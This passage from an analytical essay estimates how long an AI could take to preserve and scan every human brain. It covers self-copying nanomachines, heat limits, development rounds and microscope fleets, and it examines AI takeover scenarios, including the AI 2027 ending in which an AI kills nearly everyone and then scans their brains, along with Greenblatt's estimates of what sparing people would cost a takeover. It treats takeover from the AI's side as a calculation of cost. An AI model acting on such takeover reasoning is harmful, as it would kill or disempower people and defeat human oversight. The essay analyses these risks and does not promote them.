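Suppose each person needs one gram of scanning devices. If the devices were as dense as water and the size of Martins and colleagues' synaptobots, a gram would contain two trillion of them, each with about 120 synapses to read. At the proposed touch speed, reading them would take less than two hours, not counting travel.

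Everyone's devices together would weigh 8,300 tonnes. Starting from one microgram, the number of doublings needed is

log₂(8.3 × 10^9 grams ÷ 10^-6 grams) ≈ 53

That would take about two days at an hour per doubling, or under two months at a day per doubling. The amount per person makes little difference. Even Martins and colleagues' full set of devices would add only nine doublings if it were as dense as diamond. Starting from a single assembler of 70 million atoms, instead of a microgram of about 600 million assemblers, would add 29.

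An hour per doubling is slower than Drexler's 1,000 seconds and than the fastest bacteria, which take 15 to 20 minutes. Still, nobody knows what rate a real machine could manage, and not every copy would work. If only a share w of new copies worked, each generation would multiply the working stock by 1 + w instead of 2 (own calculation):

| Share of copies that work | Generations needed | Time at one hour each | Time at one day each |
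|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53 | 2 days | 53 days |
| Half | 90 | 4 days | 3 months |
| One in ten | 385 | 16 days | A little over a year |

The calculation also assumes that working machines never wear out. Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that real machines would eventually fail or have to stop copying themselves to do other work. If every machine made several copies before then, growth would slow only moderately.

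The machines that copy themselves need not be the ones that enter the brain. By 2003, Drexler had moved from proposing tiny free-roaming assemblers to proposing desktop factories that make other factories. An AI could multiply such factories until it had enough, then switch them all to making scanning devices. The arithmetic is about the same as for self-copying scanners, but these devices could not copy themselves, so a faulty one could not multiply inside someone's head.

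Engineered cells already copy themselves, and yeast companies grow far more than 8,300 tonnes a year. If modified cells could scan a brain, growing enough of them would be a familiar industrial problem, though making them clean enough to put into a brain would be harder than making baker's yeast.

### Limits from heat and raw materials

Freitas studied how fast self-copying machines could convert living matter into more of themselves, to see whether people could detect them in time. He concluded that waste heat would be the main limit on their speed, and the same reasoning applies to a factory. Following Drexler, he estimated that building a kilogram of carbon-rich machinery would release about 100 megajoules. Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules might be possible in theory, but nobody knows how to build a system that efficient. For comparison, plants release about 38 megajoules for each kilogram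 of carbon they capture.

Making 8,300 tonnes of devices at 100 megajoules per kilogram would release as much energy as the world's power stations generate in about four minutes. If the last doubling took an hour, the factories would give off about 115 gigawatts of heat, roughly 3 per cent of the world's average electricity output (own calculation). This is a lot of heat to remove, but the AI could spread production over many sites or slow the last few doublings.

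Cooling within each factory would be a tighter limit. A kilogram of machinery that copied itself every hour would give off 28 kilowatts. If cooling could remove only one kilowatt per kilogram, each doubling would take at least 28 hours, however fast the arms could move. Running hotter would also cause more errors. Freitas gives the example of a tiny force sensor that misreads 0.2 per cent of the time at room temperature and 3 per cent at 227 °C.

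Freitas found that published nanomachine designs contain up to 8 per cent sulphur, compared with about 0.2 per cent in the human body and 0.05 per cent in the Earth's crust. Machines that scavenged all their materials from their surroundings might therefore take up to 41 times as long to collect it. A factory supplied with purified chemicals would avoid this delay. At 8 per cent, it would need about 660 tonnes of sulphur, a trivial amount for industry.

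These limits would be far more serious for heavy equipment. In one of Freitas's examples, heat forces growth to slow once the machines weigh about 50 million tonnes, roughly 6,000 times the combined mass of everyone's devices. The one-year microscope fleet described earlier would weigh 13 trillion tonnes, more than twice Freitas's estimate for all living things. Molecular manufacturing would therefore help far more with building scanners that weigh a gram than with speeding up production of today's microscopes.

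### What a superintelligence would add

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), expect a superintelligence to develop powerful technology much faster than human researchers could. In the example Yudkowsky has used for years, the AI designs proteins, has existing laboratories make them, and uses them to build a first generation of molecular tools. Each generation makes a better one, until the tools can build diamond-like machines. He offers this as a minimum for what such an AI could do and expects it to find something better.

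Their argument depends on how much a sufficiently clever mind could learn from little data. Yudkowsky noted that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold. In 2020, AlphaFold 2, a narrow AI system, predicted the shapes of most proteins well. An AI could also run thousands of experiments at once and choose the most informative ones.

titotal thinks that experiments would hold it back. Nobody can solve the equations of quantum chemistry exactly for large systems, and approximations become expensive quickly. For one of the most trusted methods, doubling the size of the molecule takes about 128 times as much computing. Good simulations can run for days or weeks on supercomputers. In the laboratory, somebody has to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and work out why the last attempt failed. An AI could build robots to do this, but it would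 first have to build them without nanotechnology.

One commenter on the review thought a patient AI could tolerate even months of simulation. Another argued that an AI might need nanotechnology to get the computing power to invent nanotechnology. That seems too strong, because the AI could buy or build additional ordinary computers.

AlphaFold 2 showed that software could replace much slow laboratory work, but it learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had determined over five decades. No comparable dataset exists for diamond surfaces or molecular gears. A superintelligence would therefore start with a large advantage in designing proteins and a much smaller one in designing dry machines built from such parts.

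Parallel testing would help most with separate parts. Suppose that a machine has 50 protein parts and one design in five works. Testing 40 designs for each part, or 2,000 in all, would give a 99 per cent chance of at least one working version of every part after a single round (arithmetic). But the parts would still have to work together, and the AI could learn about most of those failures only by assembling the machine. As with the scanning chemistry, development time would then depend mostly on the number and length of successive rounds (own calculation):

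| Rounds that must follow one another | One day each | One week each | One month each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 days | 10 weeks | 10 months |
| 100 | 3 months | 2 years | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 3 years | 19 years | 83 years |

Yudkowsky and Soares's view corresponds roughly to the top left of the table, and titotal's to the bottom right. For engineered biology, a week per round is plausible in an automated laboratory, because cells need time to make the proteins. A hundred rounds would be modest for a machine unlike anything in nature, so two years is a reasonable middle guess if the superintelligence cannot do much better than that. Nobody knows how many rounds dry machines would need, and it's possible that no number would be enough. Tests in living brains would add more delays, since a device that seems safe for a week could cause damage after a year.

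### Evidence that would settle more of it

The best test of whether nanotechnology can be designed quickly is how often new designs work the first time. If AI systems could predict the results of unfamiliar experiments and design complex molecular machines correctly in one or two rounds, slow experiments would matter less than titotal thinks. Success with single proteins is limited evidence, because their designers have so much data to learn from. High success rates for materials without such data would be much stronger evidence. If success rates fell sharply whenever designers combined several moving parts, the sceptics would have the better case.

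Testing whether dry machines are possible requires different experiments. Researchers could have a tool deposit a few hundred atoms in a row on diamond or silicon and measure how often it makes mistakes. Jones suggested cheaper starting points, such as calculating whether proposed gears keep their shape and simulating a whole machine, including the vibration of its supports. He wrote that he would reject a $50 million proposal to develop Drexler's technology but would give the applicants $2 million to do such preliminary studies and come back in two years. If the best designs failed those tests, proponents would have reason to lose confidence, although the failure of diamond would not rule out every other material.

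Commenters on titotal's review disagreed about how much such a failure should matter. Some said a superintelligence could still take over by other means, so the case for worrying about it did not depend on diamond machines. Others answered that people should lose at least a little confidence whenever their favourite example turns out not to work. Scanning a brain in place allows fewer alternatives than a takeover does, because the devices have to fit between neurons, read connections and leave the person alive. Ruling out dry machines would therefore rule out most existing proposals for scanning a living brain, leaving those that engineered biology could carry out.

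## How long the whole sequence would take

An AI could preserve the brains of 99 per cent of living people in about eight months, if they cooperated, but would then need decades to read them on Earth. Scanning living brains in place might take under three years, most of it spent developing devices that may not be possible. Destructive scanning without preservation would take about 40 years even if industry doubled every month. Today's instruments would scan fewer than one person in 30,000 within a century.

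### Which stages can overlap

Robots could build operating tables, pumps and vehicles while experiments on the fixative were still running, because those machines don't depend on the exact recipe. Most of the microscopes would have to wait for a settled design. The campaign to reach people can begin with the first working stations, and read-out can begin with the first preserved brain. Roughly, then,

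time to 99% capture = the longer of development and building + the campaign

If development takes six months, building the stations in one month instead of six saves no time. Making self-copying molecular devices would overlap least with the scanning campaign. Half of the devices would appear in the last doubling, so most people couldn't be scanned until production was almost finished.

### Present instruments and ordinary industry

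If the world spent a tenth of its output, or $12 trillion a year, on beam-deflection electron microscopes that cost $500,000 each and lasted five years, about 120 million would be running at any time. At 490,000 microscope-years per brain, they would scan about 245 people a year. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of what neuroscience could contribute to making AI safe, gives a similar figure of roughly 50,000 microscopes running for a decade, or 500,000 microscope-years, per human brain.

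If the economy kept doubling about every 20 years and the project kept its share of it, the project would scan about 220,000 people in a century. Scanning everyone would take about 400 years, and after those 20 doublings the economy would be about a million times its present size. Imaging takes nearly all of that time, and the estimate leaves out the cost of tracing. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* scales up a budget for a mouse connectome, most of which pays people to correct the tracing software's mistakes, and estimates that one human brain would cost $20 trillion to $59 trillion. At that price, $12 trillion a year would pay for one brain every two to five years.

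Faster electron microscopes would help less than they seem to. *ZoomSEM* (2026) describes software that sharpens quick, coarse images, making scanning electron microscopes up to 30 times faster. At the full 30-fold speedup, the multibeam instrument would need about 35,000 microscope-years per brain instead of 1.05 million. But each instrument costs $4 million, so the same budget would scan only about 430 people a year (arithmetic). The software also fills in detail based on other images, so it could add a convincing fibre that isn't there. *ZoomSEM* reports that the software preserved fine structures well in several kinds of tissue, which is encouraging, but scanning a whole brain would be a much harder test.

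### Preserving first and scanning later

The AI would have to choose a fixative that suited its scanning method, so this section assumes six months of development, the upper end of the earlier estimate. In that time, factories with the capacity of today's car industry could build 46 million stations. If the mean time to reach someone is seven days for most people and 70 days for the most remote 2 per cent, the campaign would reach 99 per cent coverage after about two months, or eight months from the start (arithmetic).

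About 35 million people would die of ordinary causes before their turn, and 83 million would still be waiting when 99 per cent had been captured. The weakest assumption is that everyone would cooperate. Few healthy people would volunteer, so eight months is close to a lower limit.

Read-out would take about 65 years if the microscope industry doubled every year until it used 1 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth.

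### Destructive scanning by a fast-growing industry

An AI could preserve each brain only when a microscope was free, instead of preserving them all first. If industry doubled every month, the microscope fleet would reach the 1 per cent energy limit in about two and a half years and then run at that size for another 38 years. At today's death rate, around 1.3 billion people would die before their brains were scanned (own calculation).

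Raising the limit to 10 per cent of sunlight would cut the total to about six years. But at ordinary efficiency, solar panels would have to cover almost the whole surface of the planet.

Preserving everyone first would save more than a billion of those people's brains and wouldn't slow the read-out. An AI would therefore have little reason not to do this unless fixed brains deteriorated in storage or stored tissue failed to swell.

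### Molecular devices in living brains

If in-place scanning needs 100 rounds of development at a week each, development would take just under two years. Making a gram of devices for each person would take two months at one doubling a day. Reaching everyone at the vaccination rate of June 2021 would take another six months, and the scan itself would add a few days. The total is about two years and eight months, with capture and read-out finishing together.

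About 150 million people would die of ordinary causes before they could be scanned, and the scans would also miss anyone who refused. The estimate assumes that the devices are possible and that 100 rounds are enough. It doesn't include long safety trials, which could easily add a year.

| Case | 99% capture | Read-out complete | People missed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present instruments, ordinary industry | Never, for people now alive | About 400 years | Nearly everyone | A tenth of world output goes on microscopes |
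| Preservation first | 8 months | 65 years | 35 million die first, 83 million not yet reached | People cooperate |
| Destructive scanning, monthly doubling | 40 years | 40 years | 1.3 billion die first | Solar panels cover a third of the land |
| Molecular devices in place | 2 years 8 months | 2 years 8 months | 150 million die first, 83 million not yet reached | The devices work after 100 weekly rounds |

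The 99 per cent refers to people alive at the time, so it leaves out those who have already died.

### Changing one input tenfold

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others fixed (arithmetic).

| Case and result | Input changed | Ten times better | As assumed | Ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present instruments: people scanned in a century | Work per brain | 2.2 million | 220,000 | 22,000 |
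| Preservation first: 99% capture | Number of stations | 8 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| Preservation first: 99% capture | Mean time to reach someone | 7 months | 8 months | 2 years |
| Preservation first: read-out | Microscope speed at the same power | 31 years | 65 years | 410 years |
| Monthly doubling: read-out | Microscope speed at the same power | 6 years | 40 years | 380 years |
| Monthly doubling: read-out | Doubling time | 38 years | 40 years | 60 years |
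| Devices in place: whole job | Rounds of development | 10 months | 2 years 8 months | 20 years |
| Devices in place: whole job | Doubling time of the device factories | 2 years 6 months | 2 years 8 months | 4 years |

More stations would barely shorten the eight months, since preparation takes six of them and finding remote people takes most of the rest. For the microscope fleets, a tenfold gain in speed at the same power would cut the time from 65 years to 31 in one case and from 40 years to 6 in the other.

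The in-place estimate depends mostly on development, which is also the hardest input to estimate.

### Destructive and in-place scanning compared

| | Destructive scanning, with preservation first | In-place scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Months to capture everyone, decades to read the brains | Days per person and months for everyone, once the devices exist |
| Coverage | Could pass 99% with full cooperation, which is unlikely | Could match a popular vaccine if people trusted it |
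| Survival | Kills everyone it captures | Meant to leave people unharmed, but nobody has tested it |
| Chance to repeat | None once the microscopes have used up the tissue | Devices could rescan at any time |
| Transport needed | A station for several hours per person, then 12 million tonnes of brains to store | About a gram of devices per person, plus receivers |
| Unproven technology needed | Expansion with fast light-sheet imaging, clean cutting and automatic tracing | Molecular machines that can sense, send data and leave the brain safely |

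The unproven steps in destructive scanning extend work that laboratories already do on small samples. If one of them failed, electron microscopes could still do the scanning, though far more slowly, a fallback that in-place scanning lacks.

### How long an AI might wait

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would slow an AI's industrial expansion, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. Scanning everyone would have to cause a shorter delay than this to be the faster option, though the estimate doesn't show how long an AI would be willing to wait.

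Most of the eight months needn't add any delay. Binder expects a slow start, so an AI would be short of machinery well before it needed the land people live on. It could build stations and test fixatives in the meantime.

At $30,000 each, about the price of a car, 46 million stations would cost $1.4 trillion, or 1.2 per cent of a year's world output. In an economy that puts everything into growth, giving up 1 per cent of a year's output sets growth back by about 1 per cent of a year, so building the stations would delay the AI's growth by about four days. Building only the 3.8 million needed for a year-long campaign would delay it by about eight hours (arithmetic).

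By this measure, an AI would lose between seven and 90 times as much from a one-month delay as from preserving people. Greenblatt's guesses for uploads and for preserving the Earth differ by a factor of a thousand. The comparison is loose, because his figure for the Earth covers the whole environment and the four days leave out the chemicals and the campaign itself. Still, the saving looks too small to matter much to an AI that cared about people at all. Greenblatt told a commenter something similar, that keeping people physically alive doesn't take much more than uploading them. He also expected that anyone who ensured their survival would care about what they wanted.

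The commenter also thought stored uploads would suit the widest range of buyers, from altruists to curious collectors, and that some buyers might prefer people kept exactly as they were. This would be an advantage because the AI would have to decide before it knew whether aliens or other buyers existed or what they would pay for.

Greenblatt makes exceptions for AIs that are impatient or racing one another. Such an AI would not want a 40-year programme. If it needed the land at once, even a two-month campaign might be too long, so it might scan only a small sample of people, or nobody.

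### The race ending of AI 2027

The scenario AI 2027 has two endings, and brain scans appear in the one where the AI companies keep racing. By the end of 2028, factories run by AI are producing a million robots a month. In early 2030, an AI called Consensus-1 builds around people for about three months, then decides they are in the way and kills nearly everyone within hours. Robots then "scan the victims' brains, placing copies in memory for future study or revival." According to a footnote, arguably only a few people actually died. A later passage describes a memory bank that holds genomes and, "when appropriate", brain scans of humans and other living things.

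The scenario doesn't calculate any of this or insist on its details. It compares guessing a superintelligence's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Still, the robots arrive after people have died, and the footnote makes sense only if they record nearly everyone well enough to revive them.

To finish the read-out in the second half of 2030, a light-sheet fleet would need about 80 per cent as much power as all the sunlight reaching the Earth (arithmetic). Reading preserved brains later would fit the scenario better, because by 2035 its AI has launched trillions of tons of material into orbit around the Sun. A fleet that could finish in one year would weigh 13 trillion tonnes and need about a six-billionth of the Sun's output, so an industry on that scale could plausibly read everyone's brain in the late 2030s.

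Preserving the brains in time would be much harder. A million robots a month at the end of 2028, with output doubling every year, would add up to about 50 million robots by mid-2030, or one for every 166 people. The scenario may involve many more, since by then its robot economy has spread over large parts of the ocean. The table shows what different numbers of robots could do if everyone died at about the same time, ignoring travel.

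| Robots | Brains perfused within 14 minutes, one per robot | Brains perfused within four hours, 15 minutes each | Time to remove and soak every brain, one hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.6% | 10% | 7 days |
| 500 million | 6% | 96% | 17 hours |
| 5 billion | 60% | Everyone | Under 2 hours |

According to Hoodline, the 14-minute limit comes from Nectome's work on pigs, in which cells were clearly damaged when perfusion began closer to 18 minutes after the heart stopped. Human brains seem to follow the same pattern less consistently. In *Mechanical perfusion in brain banking* (2025), Garrood, Keberle and colleagues studied 77 donated bodies and found that perfusion got worse as the delay after death grew, by different amounts in different parts of the brain. In earlier animal studies that they review, perfusion started to worsen after five minutes.

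The four-hour column is more speculative. Hou reports in *Circulation and Cell Function Revived in Dead Pigs' Brains* that researchers restored circulation and some cell functions in pig brains up to four hours after death by pumping in a blood substitute. That suggests better fluids might reopen vessels that ordinary fixative can't get through. But the researchers were trying to revive cells, and didn't show that every fibre was still traceable.

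Soaking brains in fixative would reach more people but leave the tissue in worse condition. Hospital staff cooled one woman's body within six hours of her death and put her brain in fixative at 20 hours, according to *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying*. Synapses were still visible, but the tissue around them was full of small holes. *Optimization of ultrastructural preservation of human brain for transmission electron microscopy* found that fine structures inside axons broke down steadily as the delay before fixation grew, while the fatty sheaths around the larger axons lasted much longer. In mice, *Effect of Postmortem Degradation on the Preservation of Viral Particles* reports the first damage at six hours, in some areas more than others.

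Cold helps considerably. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* discusses a man whose brain was short of oxygen for two days before he died and was then kept cold for three hours before perfusion. Researchers could still identify synapses in samples of it. But recognising a synapse in one image is much easier than following its axon for centimetres, and nobody has shown that a whole brain in this condition can be traced.

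With 50 million robots, Consensus-1 could preserve well under 1 per cent of people's brains as well as the best-preserved pig brains, or perhaps a tenth if better fluids allowed it four hours. Most of the other people would lie for hours or days before a robot reached them. A superintelligence might reconstruct some of the lost wiring from what remained, but how much is unknown. For only a few people to die, as the footnote suggests, billions of robots would have to be close to people already when the deaths began, or the scans would have to be made while people were still alive.

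### Scanning only some people

The phrase "when appropriate" would also fit an AI that scanned only some people. Depending on its reasons, it might scan anywhere from a handful of brains to several million.

The table applies the growth formula to samples of different sizes, starting from 10,000 light-sheet microscopes. The last row includes the limit of 1 per cent of sunlight, which the smaller samples never reach (arithmetic).

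| People scanned | Industry doubling every year | Industry doubling every month |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 years | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 13 years | 17 months |
| 1 million | 20 years | 2 years |
| Everyone | 65 years | 40 years |

Scanning a sample of a million brains would take one 8,300th of the work. The smaller workload alone would save only 13 doublings, but the sample would also need too little power for the energy limit to apply. With monthly doubling, the time would fall from 40 years to two. An AI scanning only 100 brains would not need to wait for growth. Two million microscopes at $200,000 each would finish in under ten months and cost a third of a per cent of a year's world output.

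How well the sample would replace a full scan depends on what the AI wanted it for. A million people chosen at random would almost certainly include someone from any given group of 25,000 or more, but could easily miss smaller groups, such as isolated peoples and speakers of rare languages. An AI interested in variety would therefore choose people deliberately, which would mean reaching some of the most remote places on Earth. If it valued each individual, a sample would not be enough, because it would leave out 99.99 per cent of people.

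Sampling would also remove most of the pressure to scan people who were healthy or unwilling. About a million people die every six days. If one dying person in a hundred agreed to have their brain preserved, and a station could reach the bedside in time, the AI would have a million brains in under two years.
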